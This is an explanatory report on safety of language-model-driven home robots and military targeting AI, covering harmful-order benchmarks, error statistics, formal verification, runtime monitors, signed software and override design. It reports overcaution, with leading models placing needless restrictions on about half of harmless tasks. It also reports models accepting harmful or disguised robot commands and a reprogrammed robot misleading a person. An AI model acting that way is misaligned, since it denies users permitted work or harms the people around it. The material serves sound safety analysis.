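Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2024) ran the most widely reported test of harmful orders, described in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*. They gave language models robot tasks along with personal details about the people involved, such as gender, nationality or religion. They also proposed harmful tasks, some stated openly and some only implied. According to IMPO's *Popular AI Models Aren’t Ready to Safely Power Robots*, they based the harmful tasks partly on FBI reports about technology used for abuse, such as stalking with hidden trackers.

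According to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*, every model tested discriminated and approved at least one command that could cause serious harm. Promptfoo's *LLM Robot Bias & Violence* (2024), an entry in a database of AI weaknesses, gives examples that include giving some groups lower priority for rescue and taking away a person's mobility aid.

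The study tested models that were already old by late 2025. Promptfoo's list of them includes GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and nobody building a home robot today would choose these. The researchers first posted the study in June 2024, but a journal published it in 2025, and a university summary that November still presented it as showing that robots running on popular AI models "are currently unsafe" (Lindahl, 2025).

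*EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tests current models on 1,632 decisions in generated scenes, some shown as one image and others as a sequence. The model must choose whether to go ahead, go ahead with precautions, refuse or ask a question. In the sequences, it can also recover from a failure or call a human. It gets credit only if it chooses correctly, identifies the hazard and proposes a workable next step.

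In the test, Claude Opus 5.5 never agreed to a request that it should have refused outright, and GPT-6 Astra agreed in about 1% of cases or fewer. On this evidence, the leading models have largely stopped accepting plainly harmful orders. The test doesn't show whether they still discriminate. A model also can't easily refuse an order whose purpose is hidden. For example, "Put this tag in the bag by the door" sounds like tidying up, even if the tag is a tracker and the bag belongs to the speaker's former partner.

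The models did much worse on ordinary chores with a hazard in them. Claude Opus 5.5, the best overall, made a fully correct decision for 56% of the single images and 62% of the sequences. It also placed needless restrictions on 49% of the harmless tasks in the single images. In sequences where GPT-6 Astra correctly decided that a task needed precautions and named the risk, the handling it proposed was still inadequate 27% of the time. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, a paper from February 2026, argues more generally that a decision can be correct in words and still be physically unsafe, because safety also depends on geometry and motion.

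Smaller models matter too, because they can run on the robot itself without an internet connection. One version of RoboBrain 2.0, a family of models built for robots, accepted 84% of the harmful requests in the sequences. Cui and colleagues also trained a small general model, Qwen3.5-2B, on safety examples. Its acceptance of harmful requests in the sequences fell from 78% to zero, but the share of harmless tasks it restricted rose from 11% to 72%, which would probably lead owners to look for a way to turn the safety training off.

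No robot moved in this test, and another AI model marked the answers. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that evaluation needs to shift from text answers to physical behaviour, where one action can change the risks of the next.

### How far to rely on a written rule

The main advantage of a written rule is that it can cover many different things. A one-sentence rule about living things includes a person's hand, a hamster and a houseplant, and a model can apply it to objects its engineers never considered. The other methods in this report require someone to choose the categories or measurements in advance.

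Nobody can guarantee that a model will follow rules given in words, and small error rates add up. Parada notes that a task lasting several minutes can involve hundreds of decisions. Suppose a planner proposes something dangerous once in 10,000 decisions, and a reviewer catches nine in ten of those proposals. A robot that does ten tasks a day, with 300 decisions in each, would do something dangerous about once a month, far more often than engineers would allow an emergency stop to fail.

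Even that estimate assumes that the planner and the reviewer make unrelated mistakes. If both are versions of the same model and use the same camera, they may both miss a toddler in a dark hallway. A limit on joint force still works, because it doesn't depend on recognising the toddler.

DeepMind's own documents are cautious. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and warns that the feature that stops work when a person approaches is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* recommends separate low-level controllers to prevent collisions and limit force. The card for ER 2, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to employ the model where a malfunction could foreseeably cause death or injury. That is a rule for people, and a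 strict reading would exclude many jobs around a small child. (Anthropic likewise cited unreliability when it refused to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons.)

For now, it makes sense to use written rules to decide which tasks a robot attempts, and measured limits to control its speed and force. AutoRT already worked this way in 2024.

### Home humanoids on sale

NEO, a humanoid from the company 1X, is meant to do chores such as folding laundry and tidying shelves. It costs $20,000 and weighs 66 pounds (30 kilograms), according to Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes*. Contrary Research's *1X*, an investor profile from 2026, reports that the company has begun its first deployments with consumers. Figure and Tesla had also announced plans to ship household humanoids by the end of 2026, according to The Robot Report.

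Some of NEO's safety features are physical, and a buyer could check them. 1X says a soft polymer lattice covers all the hardware, and that rings at the robot's ears show its status. The padding should make collisions less painful, but like weak motors, it isn't a built-in rule.

The claims about autonomy are closer to advertising. iFixit notes that 1X promotes NEO as able to do many tasks by itself, but that owners can also schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through a chore. Gadget Review reports that these operators wear virtual-reality headsets and see through the robot's cameras, and that early hands-on reports suggest NEO needs them often. During such a session, the operator makes many of the judgements that a constitution would guide in an autonomous robot. Owners can also pilot NEO remotely, so the software needs a dependable check on who is in control, which the hijacked Ecovacs vacuums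 lacked.

*1X NEO*, an entry in the Robots in Life product directory, lists rules of this kind. The owner has to approve each session, and can close off rooms, set permitted hours and have the software blur people in the video. If NEO's software enforces these settings, they are built-in rules, and probably the most useful ones it has. However, a directory entry is weak evidence that the settings work, and they protect privacy more than they prevent injury.

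1X appears to have published much less about rules for NEO's own behaviour. Its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told NVIDIA's podcast that for robots to learn things like being careful around a pet, "they have to live and learn among us". He was describing a norm that a robot learns through training, which gives a buyer no text to inspect. Failure First's directory entry *1X Technologies* records no public safety white paper.

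No limit on NEO's contact force seems to be public either. The ISO formula for factory arms, only a rough guide here, would allow a rigid machine of NEO's weight to hit someone's chest at up to about half a metre per second. Gadget Review gives NEO's walking speed as 2.5 miles per hour, or 1.1 metres per second. The padding may reduce the force of a collision enough to allow that speed, but a buyer can't tell unless 1X publishes measured forces.

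## Testing that a rule holds and stays in force

A buyer could learn from measured contact forces how hard a robot can hit someone, but not how often it fails to detect a person. A rule about people has no effect if the software hasn't recognised a person, and the software reports no error when this happens.

### When the machine misreads the scene

Suppose a home robot's detector misses a person once in 1,000 encounters. A million of these robots, each with 20 encounters a day, would have 20,000 misses a day. Most misses would be harmless, because the person moves away or a force limit softens the contact. But if one miss in 10,000 led to an injury, the robots would injure two people a day.

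An average miss rate also doesn't show which people the detector misses. A detector that misses someone in one video frame can still detect them a fraction of a second later, but one that can't recognise a person lying on the floor will probably fail in every frame. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found that people rated a detector lower when the person it missed was in danger or when it missed the person in more of the images. Makers could report those cases separately instead of publishing one percentage.

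A weapon's software can also make the opposite mistake and flag a civilian object as military. Suppose a classifier finds 95% of military objects and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. Its flags are more reliable when a larger share of the objects in view are military.

| Military objects per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% |
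| 100 | 95 | 18 | 16% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |

An army might test this classifier on a range where half the objects are tanks and find that nearly every object it flags is a target. But in a valley where only 10 objects in 1,000 are military, it would wrongly flag about 20 objects, or about two in three of those it flagged. Requiring a second sensor with the same error rates to flag the object too would cut the wrong flags to about 0.4, but only if the two sensors' mistakes were unrelated. They might not be, since both could wrongly flag a civilian lorry built on a military chassis.

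Real error rates also vary with conditions. The Brennan Center cites reports that in 2024 Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, correctly identified a tank about 60% of the time in good weather and 30% in snow. Newer models are probably better, but testing them in good weather would still reveal little about how they perform in snow. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that targeting models can misidentify civilian vehicles in unfamiliar terrain.

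Even a correct detection can contribute to a wrongful attack. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 US raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, during which Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, a claim the US military rejected. If his account is true, Maven detected the vehicle correctly and the mistake was about who was inside, which a vehicle detector doesn't measure.

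Home robots have a similar problem with the relationships between objects. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) discusses CORE, software that works out safety rules from camera images and keeps a robot inside the resulting boundaries. In 30 trials with a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing a boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one.

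Tsai and colleagues also describe a robot that moves a desk lamp whose cord has caught on the handle of a glass pitcher. The arm keeps a safe distance from the pitcher but still drags it off the table. In another example, someone interrupts a robot while it is rinsing paint out of a dark cloth, and later asks it to wipe a pale chair. If its task record lists the cloth as "cleaned", the robot may spread paint on the chair while following a rule to use only clean cloths.

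### How many clean trials a claim needs

If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because a robot that fails with probability p in each trial has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of completing n trials without a failure, and that chance falls below 5% when n is about 3/p. Showing with the same confidence that the failure rate is under 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials if the robot never fails, or about 47,000 if it fails once.

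By this standard, the 12 successful emergency stops of the Unitree humanoid rule out only failure rates above about 22%. (The 3/n shortcut is slightly too high for so few trials.) *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes a Bayesian alternative, which initially assumes that every failure rate is equally likely, then updates that assumption with the results. The estimate is (failures + 1)/(trials + 2), or about 7% for the humanoid. This is an average over the possible rates, so the true rate could well be higher.

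Engineers expect a conventional emergency stop to fail dangerously only about seven times per billion hours. Testing alone can't establish that reliability, because it would take roughly 430 million hours without a failure, or 49 years with 1,000 robots running day and night. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the known failure rates of simple parts, which is a good reason to build the stop from them.

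Self-driving cars have the same problem. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that proving a car safe through driving alone would take millions or billions of miles. Developers therefore prefer to test selected dangerous scenarios, which finds faults faster but doesn't show how often the car will fail in ordinary use. The faults it finds may also be ones that rarely cause failures. Fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents a hundred times as many failures as fixing ten faults that each cause one every 5,000 years.

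The 3/n calculation assumes that the failure rate stays constant and that the trials resemble real use. Changed surroundings break these assumptions. If only 1,000 of the 30,000 clean trials took place in dim light, the bound for dim light is 1 in 333, not 1 in 10,000. For this reason, *CUBICS* (2026) describes methods that estimate reliability separately for different conditions. Software updates also break the assumptions, because the trials tested the old version.

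Ordinary trials cannot show how often a weapon will fail against an enemy. They sample situations roughly as they occur, but an enemy looks for a situation in which the weapon fails and then repeats it. If a certain pattern of paint makes the classifier mistake a tank for a bus, the pattern might never appear in 30,000 trials and then appear on every enemy tank a month later. Testers can hire people to look for such weaknesses, and they will find some, but nobody can calculate a failure rate for a real war from what they find.

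Whoever commissions the tests should decide what failure rate is acceptable before seeing the results, as *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends to US agencies. The paper says this threshold can identify clearly intolerable systems but doesn't prove that systems with lower failure rates are safe. The Pentagon requires "sufficient confidence" in its weapons but doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate.

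### What each method can prove

Formal verification uses logic, not repeated trials, to show that a program has some property in every possible case. It works best on small programs, such as a command filter. In *Safe-ROS* (2025), Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis verified a stop function for a four-wheeled robot that inspects nuclear sites. The rule required the robot to stop immediately when it detected an obstacle within 5 centimetres. A model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, confirmed that whenever the function registers "too close", it eventually registers "stopped". The researchers also proved that a stop request replaces every drive command with a speed of zero.

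The proof uses the word "eventually" because the model checker can't represent time, so it would still hold if the robot took a minute to stop. With the braking figures used earlier for a vacuum, a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second needs 7.5 centimetres to stop. It would hit the obstacle without violating the proven property. The proof also doesn't cover the laser scanner, the operating system or the software that carries messages between the robot's programs.

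Benjumea and colleagues therefore tested the robot as well. In simulation, the navigation software steered it too close to obstacles so often that they had to adjust the software's settings, and the stop function still triggered several times after that. In a laboratory, they moved obstacles around while the robot was driving, and it stopped every time.

A proof can also fail to match the code that runs. Benjumea and colleagues proved the rule about drive commands for a model of their Python program, and a programmer could make a mistake when translating between the two. Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, avoids this by writing a safety monitor in Lean, a language in which proofs can be about the program's own code. The monitor compares distance, speed and force with stored limits, assigns one of four risk levels, and commands the robot to continue, slow down or make one of two kinds of stop.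 Rashid proved that the robot can continue normally only when the risk level is "safe", and that the monitor always selects the mildest response its policy allows.

These theorems hold for any limits someone enters, so if an installer sets the stopping distance to one millimetre, the proofs are still valid but the robot is dangerous. Rashid hasn't yet connected the monitor to a physical robot or live sensors.

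Researchers can verify ethical rules in the same way. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* proved that a model of Winfield's consequence engine chooses actions that keep humans from harm whenever possible. But the paper takes the ethical priorities as given and concedes that its simple way of expressing them won't suit many situations at home, such as when a person's privacy conflicts with a duty to report something.

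For larger learned systems, researchers can sometimes prove a limit on how often the robot breaks a rule. *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes a "shield" that takes effect whenever the robot enters a situation the system has not certified as safe. The shield interrupts the robot's work more often when more situations are uncertified. Better training can therefore make the robot both safer and more useful.

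Simulation lets developers run tens of thousands of encounters overnight, including ones too dangerous to try with people. The results apply to the real robot only as far as the simulation is realistic, and Zhao and colleagues say that nobody has a rigorous way to work out the level of risk from how realistic a simulation is. Developers can at least run a sample of the same scenarios in simulation and on the real robot, and check whether it fails in the same ones.

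Field trials include real sensors, floors and people, but they are slow, so they are worth designing carefully. Tsai and colleagues propose running trials in pairs, keeping the lamp, the pitcher and the request the same and varying only whether the cord can pull the pitcher. If the robot moves the lamp in the same way both times, it has not taken the cord into account. Two trials can reveal this weakness, which would stay hidden in thousands of trials with untangled lamps.

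Runtime monitoring continues after the robot goes on sale. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor that learns from successful runs of a task and needs no examples of failure. It checks whether the robot's successive plans are consistent, while a vision-language model checks video for progress on the task. Sentinel detected over 97% of unknown failures in simulated and real tasks. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) estimates progress from the internal activity of the model that controls the robot, and raises an alarm when the robot falls behind. It outperformed the other monitors tested on a real robot, but it may miss failures that barely change the model's activity.

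Both monitors check whether a task is going wrong, not whether the robot has broken a safety rule. A robot can make good progress chopping vegetables while a child's hand is on the board. A monitor may also raise the alarm too late. A late alarm matters little if the robot is struggling to fold a shirt, but a great deal if it has already dropped a pan of hot oil.

A safety case combines these kinds of evidence in a structured argument. It starts with a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence and assumptions for each. For a home robot, the main claim might be "This robot will not injure a person by hitting them in the homes it is sold for". It would need at least four supporting claims:

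- the force limit is low enough, based on injury research that includes children and frail adults;
- the command filter enforces the limit, based on a formal proof and measured collisions;
- the sensors detect people early enough, based on field trials in different lighting and with people lying down;
- nobody can turn off the filter unnoticed, based on attempts by security testers.

Laying out the argument this way makes gaps easier to find. A reviewer could ask whether the trials included people in wheelchairs, or whether the measured collisions included a hand trapped against a wall. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their robot still needs a full safety case. This would define safe states and recovery procedures, because a robot that stops beside a hazard isn't necessarily safe.

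The maker usually writes the safety case and has an interest in a favourable conclusion, so an independent reviewer should check it. The safety case also needs updating as field data and near misses come in. For home robots, the claim about tampering probably has the weakest research behind it. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focus on physical safety and fewer on cybersecurity.

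### Who can change the rule

A rule that passes every test can still change later if an owner alters a setting, the maker sends an update, an attacker takes control, or a commander loads new target criteria.

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) shows how small a harmful change can be. The experiment used two small humanoid robots, one playing a human and the other an assistant. The "human" chose between two buttons, and the assistant knew which brought a reward and which a penalty. The assistant predicted which button the "human" was heading for, and if it was the wrong one, it waved and pointed to the right one.

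The researchers then changed the one line of code that determined whose outcome counted and whether a good outcome was desirable. With one version of the line, the assistant ignored the "human" and took the reward for itself. With another, it directed the "human" away from the right button and did nothing to prevent a wrong choice, although it gained nothing by doing so.

Vanderelst and Winfield argue that this risk is inherent in ethical robots. To protect people, a robot has to predict what will harm them, and anyone who controls the robot can use the same predictions to cause harm. The argument applies to some rules more than others. A hacker who disables a vacuum's cliff sensor only makes the vacuum less safe, but one who reverses the goal of a robot that understands its owner's habits and weaknesses can turn it against the owner.

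A determined designer could build a harmful robot from scratch even if everyone else gave up on ethical robots. The experiment is more worrying for robots already in people's homes, because an attacker would find the predictive software installed and working. It is also a reason to use simple rules wherever they are sufficient.

### Signed software, logs and protected stops

The standard defence against altered code is signed software. The maker computes a short number, called a hash, from the program and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. The robot stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. At every start and before every update, the robot recomputes the hash and refuses to run the program if the signature doesn't match. Changing even one line changes the hash, so a hacker without the secret key could not install the altered version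 of Vanderelst and Winfield's program.

A valid signature shows who approved the software but doesn't show that it is safe. An attacker may be able to install an old signed version with a known flaw unless the robot blocks downgrades. The signature has to cover the settings as well as the code, because changing a stopping distance can be as dangerous as changing a program. Signing also doesn't protect against features the maker included deliberately, such as the Roomba's Full mode, which turns off its stair protection. The DJI Romo's flaw was on the company's servers, so checking the software on the vacuum would not have revealed it.

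Vanderelst and Winfield considered having robots confirm their ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable any robot that failed the check. They thought this was feasible but unlikely to stop determined designers or hackers. A designer could leave the check out. The check would still help protect an honest maker's robots against casual tampering, but a server fault could disable every robot at once.

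Updates are harder to handle because they fix faults but can also introduce new ones, and repeating 30,000 trials for every update is rarely practical. It helps to keep the safety rule in a small filter, separate from the large model that plans the robot's work. The maker can then replace the model every month without invalidating the proof about the filter, but any claim about how well the new model recognises people needs new evidence.

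A log can help people find out what changed if it records the software version, every change to a safety setting and every override, along with who made it. If each entry contains a hash of the one before, editing or deleting an entry breaks the chain of hashes. Someone with full control of the robot could rewrite the whole chain, so a copy has to be stored somewhere else. For a home robot, that copy could reveal a good deal about the family, which is a reason to record safety events rather than continuous video.

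Regulators are starting to ask for such measures. A draft European standard on protecting machinery from corruption, listed in iTeh's *Safety of machinery* (2026), covers cryptography, secure interfaces and tracing logs. It supports the EU Machinery Regulation, which exempts most robot vacuums. *Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's draft ethics standard for humanoid robots calls for tamper-proof IDs. An ID can help investigators trace a robot to its maker or owner, but doesn't by itself show whether anyone has changed the robot's rules.

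A protected stop function is the last defence. Ideally it runs on its own circuit or processor between the main computer and the motors, and the main computer has no command that can turn it off. It should also stop the robot if it loses contact with the main computer. In their work on household robots, Tsai and colleagues similarly assume that the parts that carry out tasks may fail but must not be able to bypass the safety mechanism.

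A stop that does more than cut the power is harder to protect. A robot carrying a hot drink past a dog should put the drink down safely before it shuts off. The stop function then has to control the arm and find a clear surface, so it is no longer a simple circuit that engineers can easily verify. A reasonable compromise is to have two stops, a careful one that puts down the load and a simple one that cuts the power if the careful one takes too long. A humanoid that falls over without power needs a stop that keeps it balanced instead of a power cut.

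### Should an operator be able to override the rule?

The best argument for an override is that rules give the wrong result in situations their designers did not foresee. A home robot that keeps half a metre away from people can't reach someone who has fallen and asks for help. A person who is there can see that the rule is wrong and can be held responsible for breaking it. Without an official override, owners may also get around the rule more crudely, such as by taping over a sensor, which leaves no record and may stay in place for years.

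However, attackers can exploit any override, and people in a hurry are tempted to use it. An operator who has cleared 50 false alarms will probably clear the next alarm without looking. Tsai and colleagues also point out that a command from a legitimate user can still be physically dangerous, so a robot that has checked who is speaking should still check the speed and force of the movement.

Stopping a robot's action should be easier than permitting one that a rule has blocked. Anyone near a home robot, including a guest or a child, should be able to stop it easily, because a needless stop usually does little harm. An override that permits a blocked action should apply to one rule for a short time, require the person to prove who they are, and leave a record. The rule should then come back into force automatically. The two-person override in Arkin's governor followed part of this approach.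 Some limits, such as the maximum force a home robot can use on a person, probably shouldn't have an override at all.

Even a stop command is more complicated in a weapon. An enemy who could fake the abort signal could call off attacks, so the weapon has to check where the signal came from. That check can fail, and jamming can block the real operator's signal. Stopping can also lead to deaths if the weapon was about to intercept a missile.

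An override is also useless if the operator doesn't notice the mistake, as happened with the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that in exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000. CSIS says people still check the AI's labels and that the system can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour. But its figures measure output, not how many mistakes the smaller team caught. An armed force could measure this by inserting known false targets into exercises and counting how many its operators reject.

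Commanders are the hardest people to stop from changing the rules, because they often have legitimate authority to do so. Signed software keeps outsiders from loading new target criteria, but it doesn't restrain an army that holds the signing key. The army could divide the key so that changing a legal restriction, such as the list of protected sites, requires approval from both a commander and a military lawyer. A single officer then couldn't remove the restriction during a battle. The army's leadership could still abolish this arrangement, so only a legal duty, with inspectors who can examine the software, would bind the army itself.
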